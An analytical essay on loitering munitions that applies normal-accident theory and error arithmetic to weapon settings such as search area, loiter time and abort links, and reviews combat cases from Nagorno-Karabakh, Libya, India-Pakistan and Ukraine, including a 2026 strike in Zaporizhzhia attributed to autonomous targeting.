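| Ability to wait | It circles, but the crew can't use the time | It circles, but the crew can't use the time | It circles until the operator approves |
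| Slack once the dive starts | None for the crew | None for the crew | A few seconds |
| Substitutes after launch | None | None | A second look or another operator |

The radar-seeker ranks lowest on interactive complexity because few objects can affect it and an engineer can inspect its target profile. The vehicle-seeker ranks highest because it encounters many more kinds of object, these objects alter one another's appearance, and its software may respond to features no one knew it had learned. UNIDIR mentions a story, possibly apocryphal, of software that was supposed to learn to recognise tanks but instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

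The operator-approved weapon probably falls between the other two in complexity. It searches the same ground as the vehicle-seeker and adds a radio link, a display and a crew, all of which can fail. But Perrow's measure of complexity is based on interactions that operators do not see or understand in time, and this operator sees more than either of the other crews. This placement is the least certain of the three, because the operator-approved system could be the most complex if software proposes the targets and one person handles several weapons.

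The two weapons without links are the most tightly coupled. The operator-approved weapon is much more loosely coupled until the dive, then almost as tightly coupled as the others. Scharre recounts a case from the 1999 air war over Kosovo that shows how little time may remain. The crew of an American F-15E were steering a bomb by its infrared camera towards a reported radar. The picture became clear 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. A review of the recording found a church and nothing that was clearly a radar.

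The radar-seeking weapon therefore stays near the dam on Perrow's chart, while the vehicle-seeking weapon belongs nearer the nuclear plant. The operator-approved weapon belongs towards the loosely coupled side, but it is still much more tightly coupled than a university because nobody can reverse an explosion.

One product can occupy more than one of these positions. On the ICRC's law and policy blog (2023), Bode and Watts noted that some manufacturers hint that their weapons could attack without human intervention. Losing contact can have the same effect as switching modes. Scharre calls a weapon "fail-deadly" if it goes on to attack new targets by itself after losing its link. This default turns an operator-approved weapon into a vehicle-seeker without a link mid-flight, and an enemy with a jammer can control when that happens.

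### Loiter time and the abort option

The effect of one setting often depends on another. A shorter loiter time reduces the number of objects that a weapon without a link can attack by mistake. For a weapon with a link, it also gives the operator less time to check a target.

The first effect appears in the example of vehicles arriving in a search area, where the risk of wrongly attacking a newcomer was about 5 per cent an hour. For the second, suppose an operator wants to watch a target for ten minutes before approving an attack, and the target is equally likely to appear at any moment of the flight. The share of targets that appear too late for a full check is then ten minutes divided by the loiter time.

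| Loiter time | Chance that a weapon without a link attacks a newcomer by mistake | Share of targets that appear too late for a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 10% | 8% |
| 6 hours | 26% | 3% |

With the 15-minute flight, the operator must let two-thirds of targets go or shorten the check, and a crew that cannot recover the munition has a reason to shorten the check. A weapon without a link should therefore loiter only as long as it needs to find its target. An operator-approved weapon needs enough extra time for a person to check the target properly. Beyond that, more hours mainly make the operator bored and give newcomers time to enter the search area.

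### A second sensor

A designer could require a camera to confirm what another sensor has found, but the two sensors will sometimes make the same error, as two munitions checking the same object would. If each sensor wrongly accepts one misleading object in ten, and a fifth of the first sensor's errors have a cause that always causes the second to err too, both will wrongly accept about 2.8 misleading objects in 100, well below the ten in 100 that one sensor alone would accept.

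UNIDIR warns that redundancy can cause accidents, because extra parts create new interactions and make a system harder to understand. Redundancy can also encourage people to take more risks. If a weapon has two sensors, somebody has to decide what it does when one is blocked. When cloud blocks the camera, for example, the weapon can be designed not to attack, which makes it useless in bad weather, or to rely on the remaining sensor. If it relies on the remaining sensor, the weather can remove the safeguard of a second check without the crew's knowledge.

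The basic false-target formula shows how much this could matter. In a hypothetical case, misleading objects are dense enough to cause 0.01 wrong attacks per square kilometre with one sensor, and the weapon still recognises a real target nine times out of ten.

| Sensors in use | Area searched | Chance of a false-target attack |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 km² | 39% |
| Two | 100 km² | 14% |
| Two | 500 km² | 49% |
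| One, because cloud blocks the other | 500 km² | 82% |

The second sensor helps a great deal if the planner keeps the search area the same. A planner who trusts it enough to search an area five times as large faces a higher risk than before, even in clear weather. In cloud, the weapon attacks a false target four times out of five, although the sensors, the fallback rule and the planner's decision may each have seemed reasonable.

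UNIDIR's warning is therefore too broad an argument against confirming sensors, but a good reason to fix the search area before adding one. The same applies to human approval. A designer may loosen the target profile, expecting an operator to catch the errors, and the operator may approve doubtful matches, assuming the software has already checked them.

### Well-run units

Some organisations handle dangerous technology with very few accidents. Researchers who study these "high-reliability organisations" attribute their record to constant attention to possible failures, learning from near misses, and leaders who defer to whoever knows most about the problem. They also describe organisations that centralise authority at some times and delegate it at others, which would answer Perrow's argument that tight coupling and complexity call for opposite arrangements.

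Scharre's main example is SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. From 1963 to 2003, when an admiral gave these figures to Congress, it lost one, the *Scorpion*, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarine design also improved over those decades, so the programme may not account for all of the change. Still, the record suggests that effort can make a substantial difference to safety, even with complicated machines that leave little room for error.

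Perrow's supporters can accept the submarine safety record and still doubt that armies could match it with munitions. Scharre notes that the submarine service is a small, specialised community, and that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He considers it effectively impossible to hold every user of autonomous weapons in many countries to the same standard. UNIDIR adds that safety competes with other aims in war. A commander may prefer radio silence to supervising a weapon, or may not want it to be so predictable that the enemy could exploit its behaviour.

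Organisations learn from near misses, but a loitering munition without a link destroys itself and sends back no record of what it nearly attacked. The people most at risk from a false-target attack are also strangers to the launch crew, whereas a submarine crew that neglects a valve endangers itself.

High-reliability methods could still help a great deal before launch, when people make all their decisions about a Harpy-type weapon. A disciplined unit could keep the search area small, refuse old target reports and have a second team check the list of signals. These practices would reduce component failures, which probably account for most false-target attacks. They would help less with a combination of faults that appears only after launch.

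### Faults from the design stage

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that both schools concentrate on what armed forces do with a system after receiving it, when contractors and procurement officials have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites research on military aviation accidents that traced 70 to 90 per cent of such decisions to the concept stage. His criticism covers the work of Scharre and Borrie, as well as that of Maas (2018), who in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* expected Perrow's problems to be especially acute in military AI.

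Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which developers settle the requirements, then design, build and test the software. Operators first try it near the end, when changes are expensive. He says this leads to confusing displays, undiscovered hazards, and known hazards that nobody fixes.

Ding examines three sets of accidents. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive figures. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar equipment in Vietnam, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for adding a climb or descent indicator, but lost the argument.

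Ding's second case is the Patriot shootdowns. He traces the identification fault to a development process in which testing with soldiers began only when the design was nearly finished. His third case is the 2017 collision between the destroyer *John S. McCain* and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's new touch-screen controls had confused the crew about who was steering. The Navy later surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

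For contrast, Ding describes a planning tool that Kessel Run, an Air Force unit, developed with frequent feedback from users. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the number of flights overloaded the tool. The team fixed it within 12 hours while users reported what they needed.

Ding deliberately chose accidents that other scholars explain with the rival theories, which makes his evidence more persuasive. In each, he finds a hazard that somebody knew about or could have learned of by asking operators. This is hard to square with the idea that the accidents arose from unforeseeable interactions.

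But three accidents can't show that the waterfall method was the decisive cause. The US military used it for much of its software, including systems that had no such accident, so the method alone doesn't explain why these ones failed. All of Ding's cases are American. He concedes that Kessel Run's success covers a single mission with different stakes, that the loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory best, and that an automatic change of track numbers, which some writers regard as a freak event, may have misled the *Vincennes* crew.

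Ding's theory is compatible with Perrow's on the main point. Ding writes that a poor development process can leave a military with a complex, tightly coupled system. On that view, Ding's theory explains how the hazard Perrow describes got into the finished weapon.

Ding's account suggests checks that Perrow's chart would not suggest. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because an error in the battery's clock had grown during long continuous operation. Engineers knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. A maker that extends a munition's loiter time from two hours to nine could make a similar mistake if it tested the software only on short flights.

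Frequent updates are harder to use as a remedy with munitions. They let engineers correct a bad target profile quickly, but an error in one update could reach every munition in stock. If a weapon has no data link, its developers also get little of the feedback that Kessel Run relied on.

### Measurement and refutation

Sammarco reported the complaint that Perrow's theory has vague definitions and no way to quantify complexity. A related complaint is that no evidence could refute the theory, because if a complex system has had no accident, a supporter can answer that the accident is still to come.

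Scharre is open to this criticism when he calls accidents inevitable over a long enough period. If each use carries a risk p, the chance of at least one accident in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a risk of one in 10,000, that is 63 per cent after 10,000 uses and 95 per cent after 30,000. The calculation is a useful warning, but with any risk above zero, even a simple machine would eventually have an accident. Inevitability in this sense therefore does not show whether a system is complex or tightly coupled.

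Later writers also use the term "normal accident" more loosely than Perrow did. Scharre uses the *Challenger* disaster to illustrate normal accidents, and UNIDIR includes Chernobyl among its examples of failures in complex, tightly coupled systems, but Perrow didn't count either as a normal accident. If his followers can't agree on which accidents count, their lists of examples are weak support for the theory.

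Scharre acknowledges that there is no straightforward formula for the likelihood of an accident in a sufficiently complex system. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the *Challenger* disaster that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later. A made-up number for a munition's complexity would be no better than the managers' estimate, and it might discourage people from looking for specific faults.

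The theory makes one claim that investigators can test by sorting accidents by cause. It predicts that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems will often come from combinations that nobody foresaw, while Ding predicts that they will come from known or discoverable faults. The two Patriot shootdowns support each prediction about equally, but two cases are too few to settle the question.

The ranking of the three munitions can be tested in the same way. It would be wrong if radar-seekers had more unexplained false-target attacks per flight than vehicle-seekers, or if operators with a working link and enough time to use it rarely stopped a bad attack. Testing it would require records of flights, aborted attacks and errors, kept in the same way for each type.

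## 2016 to 2025: combat use, jamming and the Lancet

Armies have used loitering munitions in several wars since 2016, but they mostly publish video of successful strikes. Video and wreckage often show what a munition hit but rarely show who chose the target or whether anyone could still have stopped the attack.

### The Harop over Nagorno-Karabakh

Bode and Watts date the first suspected combat use of a loitering munition to April 2016, when fighting flared between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. Footage posted online appears to show an Azerbaijani Harop over the region. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman said a Harop had struck a bus carrying Armenian military volunteers, killing seven.

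An operator normally selects the Harop's target on a video feed, so it is doubtful that the seven were the first people killed by a "killer robot", as some press coverage suggested they might be. Even if a person chose the bus, the choice may not have been careful. A bus full of volunteers looks much the same from the air as a bus full of commuters, so the operator would have needed other information to tell them apart. Nobody outside the Azerbaijani military knows what information the operator had.

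By the war of September to November 2020, Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers. The Orbiter 1K and SkyStriker are smaller Israeli munitions. Azerbaijani forces appear to have used loitering munitions first against radars and missile launchers, then against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. One video from October 2020 appears to show a Harop destroying a radar from an Armenian S-300 air-defence system. Hikmet Hajiyev, an Azerbaijani foreign policy adviser, called the weapon very effective. Open-source lists of destroyed equipment don't show which munition hit each target, so most of these losses can't be confidently credited to the Harop.

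Azerbaijan also reportedly converted old Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian air defences as bait. The radar crews gave away their positions when they tracked and fired at the biplanes. The analyst Joël Postma, quoted by Bode and Watts, writes that the Harops then picked up the radar signals and dived on the source.

Postma's account requires a radar seeker, which IAI's current brochure for the Harop does not list. With a seeker, the weapon may have selected its own target. If these Harops carried only cameras, some other sensor must have located the radars, and an operator must have selected the target and guided the munitions by video. Either method could destroy a radar, so the destruction alone does not show which was used.

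### The Harop in the India-Pakistan fighting of 2025

On 8 May 2025, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Indian Harops over places including Karachi and Lahore. It acknowledged that one drone had hit a military site near Lahore and wounded four soldiers, and reported a civilian death in Sindh province. India's defence ministry said its forces had attacked air-defence radars and knocked out a system at Lahore, but did not name the weapon.

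Both accounts can be true, since a salvo may lose many munitions and still destroy a radar. Each government also had a reason to stress its own successes. Neither explained how the crews chose their targets. Without the number of launches, nobody can work out what share of the Harops hit anything.

The civilian death could have resulted from a mistaken choice of target, a failed munition or an interception. The four settings do not control the hazard from interception. A munition that air defences bring down over a city may fall with a live warhead, and where it lands depends on where it was intercepted.

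### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish firm STM, is a seven-kilogram quadcopter with a range of 10 kilometres and a flight time of 30 minutes. In March 2020, forces of Libya's Government of National Accord pursued retreating troops loyal to the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN Panel of Experts described the pursuit a year later, in one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages.

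The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the convoys and "remotely engaged" them. It said these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Many news outlets reported that a machine had attacked people on its own for the first time.

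The panel's wording supports a weaker claim, because the "or" leaves unclear whether Kargu-2s or ordinary armed drones struck the convoys. Bode and Watts point out that the panel did not say outright that a Kargu-2 had hurt anyone or had been operating in an autonomous mode. There is also more than one way for an attack to go ahead without a data connection.

| Mode | Who picks the object | When the weapon needs a link |
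|---|---|---|
| Stored coordinates | A person, before launch | Never |
| Terminal lock | A person, on video | Until the operator sets the lock |
| Selection by the weapon | Software, by comparison with a target profile | Never |

The word "find" suggests the last of these, but the panel's paragraph cites no flight record or software analysis to confirm it. According to STM's 2018 promotional video, a user could enter a target's coordinates and leave the weapon to attack, which is the first mode. The video also showed the software detecting a parked pick-up truck, which the weapon then hit.

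STM denied the story. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. A spokesperson dismissed the panel's information as speculative and unverified. But STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and "deep learning algorithms", software that learns to recognise objects from examples. After the UN report, the company limited its claims of autonomy to navigation and described the strike as the operator's job. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed how it described the weapon without changing the weapon's functions.

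The denial doesn't establish which mode the Libyan forces used in March 2020. STM was protecting its reputation, and it described what the weapon could do, not how it was used. The old advertisements are no better as evidence, since STM then had a commercial reason to exaggerate. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* calls the Libyan case the first potential use of a fully autonomous modern weapon, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The article notes how difficult it is to prove that no human was involved somewhere.

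### A catalogue of 24 munitions

The Kargu-2 is one of 24 weapons in Bode and Watts's catalogue, the broadest published attempt to establish what people still do when they operate loitering munitions. Bode and Watts wanted the established producers well represented, so eight of the weapons are Israeli and four American. They also included newer producers, such as Turkey, China, Poland and Taiwan, and favoured weapons that armies had used in combat. They kept a few that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow, because these show what designers were trying to build.

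They left out Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has launched at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. It flies to stored coordinates and does not loiter, so they count it as a direct-attack weapon. They also left out the drones of armed groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis.

Bode and Watts wrote a descriptive entry for each weapon, with headings for its targets, its automated functions and the operator's part in an attack. Earlier datasets had instead scored weapons on whether they had particular functions. One from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute covered 381 systems, and one by the researcher Heather Roff covered 284. A written entry can preserve a contradiction between two brochures, which a yes-or-no score would hide. But other researchers can't easily recount Bode and Watts's results or test whether they would have reached the same ones.

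Some totals are available all the same. The figure for populated areas comes from Bode and Watts's summary for the Red Cross blog.

| Feature, according to makers and other open sources | Munitions out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automated navigation | 24 |
| Advertised for use in populated areas | 18 |
| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for attacks on people | 14 |
| Some form of target-recognition software | At least 8 |

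Three of the 24 mainly attack radars, eight mainly attack armoured vehicles, and 13 mainly attack people and light vehicles. The target class has therefore widened a great deal since the Harpy, towards targets that are hard to tell from civilians.

Their central finding is that makers advertise most of these munitions as requiring a person to authorise each strike, and a majority as also having an abort command, but many seem to have a "latent capability" to find and attack targets without that person. If so, the requirement for operator approval may depend on software and orders, which an army could change without buying a new weapon. Wahid Nawabi, AeroVironment's chief executive, said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

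The evidence for latent capability is weaker than the evidence for the advertised practice. Target-recognition software may only highlight an object for the operator. Makers also use "autonomous" loosely. Elbit Systems calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but says it strikes targets that an operator has designated. WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for the Warmate that works on selected targets, which sounds like a terminal lock. Horowitz has likewise complained that the autonomy companies advertise often consists of flight corrections on the way to a target that a person identified.

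Bode and Watts picked prominent weapons, so "most" means most of their list, not most munitions in the world. Their information ends in early 2023, before the terminal lock became common in Ukraine.

### What an outsider can see

After a strike, journalists and investigators usually have a crater, some fragments and perhaps a video. These reveal little about the four settings.

| Setting | What outsiders can often learn | What usually stays hidden |
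|---|---|---|
| Target class | The object that the munition hit | The stored target profile and what else would have matched it |
| Search area | The point of impact and the weapon's maximum range | The boundary that the crew loaded |
| Loiter time | The maximum endurance in the brochure | How long this flight lasted and what limit the crew set |
| Abort option | Whether the weapon carried a radio | Whether the link worked, who was watching and what the loss-of-link default was |

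Investigators can usually identify a drone's model from its wreckage. In April 2020, for example, WB Group recognised a fuselage in a photograph from Libya as one of its Warmates. The photograph did not show which side had brought it there or how it was meant to be used. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that a drone with a terminal lock and one that selects its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. Investigators can sometimes read the software, as they did after a drone struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, but only if the computer survives and its contents aren't encrypted.

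Video is slightly more informative. If it comes from the munition's own camera and reached the ground during the flight, the link was working until the picture stopped. Someone could therefore have watched the approach and, if the weapon had an abort command, perhaps used it. The footage does not show whether anyone was paying attention, or whether the software or the operator had found the target. If a second drone filmed the strike, the footage also does not show whether the munition's link was working.

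Armies also choose which videos to release, and a strike on a tank makes better publicity than a strike on a tractor or an aborted attack. Even thousands of clips would therefore give a poor estimate of how often errors occur or how often operators prevent them. The rules of engagement that determine when a crew may use an automatic mode are also seldom public. This secrecy has a military purpose, because an enemy who knew the target profile or the loss-of-link default could exploit it.

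### The Lancet and its scouts

There is much more video of the Lancet-3, made by the Russian firm ZALA Aero, than of the Harop or the Kargu-2. The Lancet-3 weighs 12 kilograms and has a range of 40 kilometres. The standard version can fly for 40 minutes, and Russian state media reported in July 2022 that a modernised version could fly for 60. Russia used few Lancets in the early months of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine but large numbers from October 2022, against howitzers, air-defence systems, radars, armoured vehicles and trucks.

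The Lancet usually works with a reconnaissance drone, such as the Orlan-10, which finds a target and reports its location. The Lancet then flies there, and its camera sends video to an operator, who can inspect the target before the attack. Used this way, it is not a search-and-strike weapon, because someone has designated the target before it arrives.

With a scout, the Lancet needs to search only the ground around the reported position and doesn't have to loiter for long, even if nobody changes the munition itself. According to the false-target arithmetic, both should reduce the number of misleading objects it passes. The crew can also compare two views of the same object. But a scout makes the chain of people and equipment longer, and Bode and Watts list the number of systems working together as one of three sources of unpredictability. A position can be out of date by the time the Lancet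 arrives, or a Lancet crew may accept the scout crew's identification without checking the picture carefully.

Ukrainian forces exploited that chain by setting out wooden and inflatable copies of guns, launchers and radars, and published footage shows Lancets diving on some of them. These were false-target attacks even though a person could see the target. Both crews missed the error, probably because they saw the same convincing shape from above. Jacques's point about paired munitions also applies to people, because a second observer adds little if the object deceives both for the same reason. The recorded decoy strikes can't provide an error rate, since whoever publishes a video may not know or admit that the target was a dummy.

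Claims that the Lancet recognises targets by itself are harder to assess. ZALA advertises it as able to locate and strike a given target autonomously. According to one press report that Bode and Watts cite, it flies to a holding area and uses its camera to find a target without human guidance. Of the 24 munitions they studied, they found references to artificial intelligence only for the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. But they describe the Lancet as having a human in the loop, and its targeting software seemed meant mainly for stationary objects.

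Wreckage and footage from 2023 do not establish whether the Lancet found targets itself or an operator selected them. The wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software. Russian footage from later that year showed a box around the target and a caption indicating a lock. Software was therefore tracking something, but an operator could have placed the box there. An investigator would need the program or a recording of the operator's commands to establish that the weapon had found the object itself.

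Many English-language articles made a similar claim about the KUB, an earlier ZALA munition, reporting that it used artificial intelligence to recognise targets. Bode and Watts traced the claim to a fact sheet from the Kalashnikov Group, ZALA's parent company. The fact sheet describes a recognition system that ZALA was developing but does not mention the KUB.

### Jamming and the terminal lock

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, Hindustan Times reports. The final approach is the worst time to lose contact, but defenders place jammers near whatever they want to protect, and a drone that descends behind trees or buildings may lose its signal even without jamming.

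Jamming can be countered with a terminal lock or by protecting the link. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the picture and the commands and can't be jammed. In 2025 it also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals.

The operator finds the target and places a marker on it. The software stores the image inside the marker and looks for the closest match in each new frame. The autopilot steers to keep that match in the centre of the picture. If jamming cuts the link, the tracking continues because the camera and computer are both on board. Soldiers call this "last-mile autonomy". The Switchblade had this kind of tracking before the war, when it was a convenience, but jamming has made it necessary for hitting a target. According to Hindustan Times, both sides now use it routinely.

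Price also helps explain how fast the lock spread. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a module with its own camera that fits onto other makers' drones. The company says the module costs from $150, adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone and makes it two to five times as likely to hit. On these figures, the drone cost of each hit falls by 40 to 78 per cent. The hit rates are the seller's claims, but even a much smaller gain would cover the module's cost.

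Software that has locked onto a target may start following something else if a lorry passes in front of the target or smoke briefly hides it. Designers respond with automatic reacquisition, a very short search for the lost target. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes this as an important use of computer vision under jamming. In a column of five lorries of the same make, software that has lost track of the third may settle on any of them. That hardly matters if all five are military, but it is serious if one is an ambulance. The Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such software compares camera images with stored examples but does not understand the situation as an operator does.

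### Ukraine's figures for 2026

Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, a figure that Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* attributes to the ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology programme. A month earlier, the ministry had said that more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision were helping its forces strike targets, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies made drones with such technology. The ministry wants every Ukrainian drone at the front to have this technology, according to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*.

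The ministry buys these drones and Brave1 promotes the companies that make them, so both benefit from good news. The tenfold rise may well be real, since the technology is cheap and jamming is severe. But it could be from 50 strikes to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. It also doesn't show whether AI-guided drones hit more often than others, because the rise could come entirely from using more of them.

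The category is also broad, including drones that keep a lock on a target an operator chose and possibly drones that find their own. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. A weapons expert explains in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) that crews can launch Hornets towards a rough area and leave the software to direct them onto military targets. The ministry says that a human decides to use the technology. That would be true of both kinds of drone, because a human still decides to launch a drone that selects its own targets.

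The ministry and Brave1 also tested the drones, each of which had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of seven companies' systems passed and were recommended for purchase, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents. These conditions test whether a drone can find and follow the right vehicle, but not whether it can ignore a bus or a tractor. The calculations for LOCAAS-type weapons suggest that rejecting wrong objects matters more for preventing false-target attacks than recognising right ones. This gap in the test is less serious when a person sets the lock, because the person rejects the wrong objects, but it is serious when the same software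 detects the target first.

### Where the terminal lock falls on the chart

Whether an operator who has set a terminal lock can still change the decision depends partly on the enemy.

| Configuration | Who chooses the target | If jamming starts during the final approach | Last chance to abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control without a lock | Operator | The attack usually fails | Shortly before impact, while the link holds |
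| Fibre-optic control | Operator | Nothing changes | Shortly before impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Terminal lock | Operator | The attack goes ahead | When the link fails, which may be just after the lock |
| Selection by the weapon, without a link | Software | Nothing changes | Launch |

With a working link, a weapon with a terminal lock is about as tightly coupled as an operator-approved weapon. If the link fails after the operator has set the lock, the weapon becomes as tightly coupled as the Harpy. The lock combines a tracker with a default to continue the attack when the link is lost, and this default tightens the coupling.

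The distance at which the operator sets the lock determines how long the weapon may fly after it can no longer be recalled. Suppose, for illustration, that the weapon approaches at 100 kilometres an hour, the link fails immediately after the lock, and bystanders enter the danger area at random, once every five minutes on average.

| Distance at which the link fails | Time to impact | Chance that a bystander arrives in that time |
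|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 4 seconds | 1% |
| 500 metres | 18 seconds | 6% |
| 2 kilometres | 72 seconds | 21% |

Locking on from farther away protects the attack against jammers with a longer reach, which is why the Ukrainian tests required a lock from at least 500 metres. It also leaves more time for the scene to change before impact, and makes the operator more likely to choose the wrong target because targets look smaller in the image.

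However, it is easy to exaggerate how much losing the final veto matters. In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, the operator picks the right object 95 times and the wrong one five times. With an unbroken link, the operator would notice two of the five mistakes during the approach and abort. In this example, jamming cuts the link in 40 per cent of attacks, before any abort, and every attack that continues hits its chosen object.

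| | Right objects hit | Wrong objects hit, on average | Wrong hits per 100 right hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a lock, attacks fail when the link does | 57 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| With a lock, attacks continue | 95 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The lock doubles wrong hits, mostly because more attacks of every kind succeed. Only 0.8 of the 3.8 wrong hits are mistakes that the operator would have stopped with a working link. An army that needed a fixed number of hits would cause about a quarter more wrong hits with the lock, but it would launch far fewer drones. It would also leave fewer live warheads on the battlefield, since a drone that loses its link without a lock still comes down somewhere. The trade-off would favour the lock less if operators caught most of their mistakes late, as the F-15E crew over Kosovo did.

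The terminal lock has about the same interactive complexity as the operator-approved weapon and much less than the vehicle-seeker without a link. The software follows only one object that a person has seen, so nothing else in the search area can trigger an attack unless the tracker switches to another object. But the lock adds a connection between enemy jamming and the operator's veto, and one jammer can remove the veto from every munition within its range. If several crews have locked onto vehicles in a column and then learn by radio that it belongs to their own side, they may all find at once that they can't call off their attacks.

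Designers could make the default response to a lost link depend on distance. A munition that lost its link more than 300 metres from its target could break off, while a closer one could continue. This would prevent the longest unsupervised approaches, but a jammer that reaches beyond 300 metres could then defeat the weapon again. Armies under heavy jamming therefore have a reason to lock on from further away. If jamming begins before the operator can see the target, the operator has nothing to lock onto, and a weapon without a cable or a relay has to find its target by itself.

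## 2025 and 2026: drones sent to an area to find a trained category of object

A drone whose software recognises a category of object can still find a target if jamming cuts off the pilot before one is in view. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "military truck", "person" and fuel storage tanks as examples of these categories, which software learns from thousands of images. Such a drone can attack anything that looks enough like its training images, whereas a terminal lock follows the single object that an operator has marked.

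Russia has tried at least two models of drone that search an area for a category of object they were trained to recognize. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* dates the first combat use of the V2U, a loitering munition, to February 2025. In May 2026, after months of trials with the V2U, Russia apparently began test flights of a modified Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone. In July a Molniya killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

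### Inside the V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, GUR, took apart a V2U drone in June 2025. It found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. The drone also contained an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller, and Chinese motors and batteries. GUR believes the V2U navigates by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable.

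GUR also reports that the V2U selects its own targets, but this can't be confirmed from its parts. Depending on its software, a Jetson Orin can match terrain, hold a terminal lock or search for a trained category. The wireless adapter shows that the drone could exchange data with another device, but perhaps only with a laptop before launch, so it doesn't show that an operator could stop an attack. Ukrainian officials have also reported Jetson Orins in an upgraded version of the Shahed and in the S-71M cruise missile, but the computer's presence doesn't confirm that these weapons select their own targets either.

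If GUR is right about the navigation, the V2U uses the same camera and computer to find its way and to recognise its target, so one problem could disrupt both. Fog, for example, could take the drone off course and also blur its view of the objects it finds there.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One failed to clear an apartment building near the station, hit a wall and exploded close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.

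The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August based on interviews with Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. They said operators had launched the drones towards the station without a radio link, and that the software had then picked the final target, most likely propane tanks.

News outlets that summarised the investigation differ on how much the operators decided. The Insider writes that the operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station. International Business Times Australia writes that they sent it to the general vicinity, and Hindustan Times that they sent it to an area without designating a target. All three accounts could be true if the operators chose the station and software chose an object there. In that case, the drone was a search-and-strike weapon, but its search area was so small that its crew knew roughly what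 it would hit, whereas a Harpy's crew may not know which town its target is in.

### Wreckage, inference and expert judgement

The case for autonomous targeting consists of physical evidence and the conclusions Ukrainian officials and outside experts drew from it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists most of the evidence.

| Claim | Basis | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras and small computers but no antennas for an operator | Recovered drones; reporters photographed the computers in two, and Nvidia identified them as Jetson Orins | The photographs don't show the drone that killed the three civilians |
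| The computer held terrain images and code for target categories | Ukrainian specialists read an unencrypted module | Ukraine is a party to the war |
| Nobody was controlling the drones in flight | They transmitted no radio signals, and the recovered drones had no antennas | A drone can receive commands without transmitting |
| The software was aiming for propane tanks | The trained categories and the tanks at the station | The drone hit a wall first |
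| These were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting | Judgement of Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington | It depends on the forensic findings |

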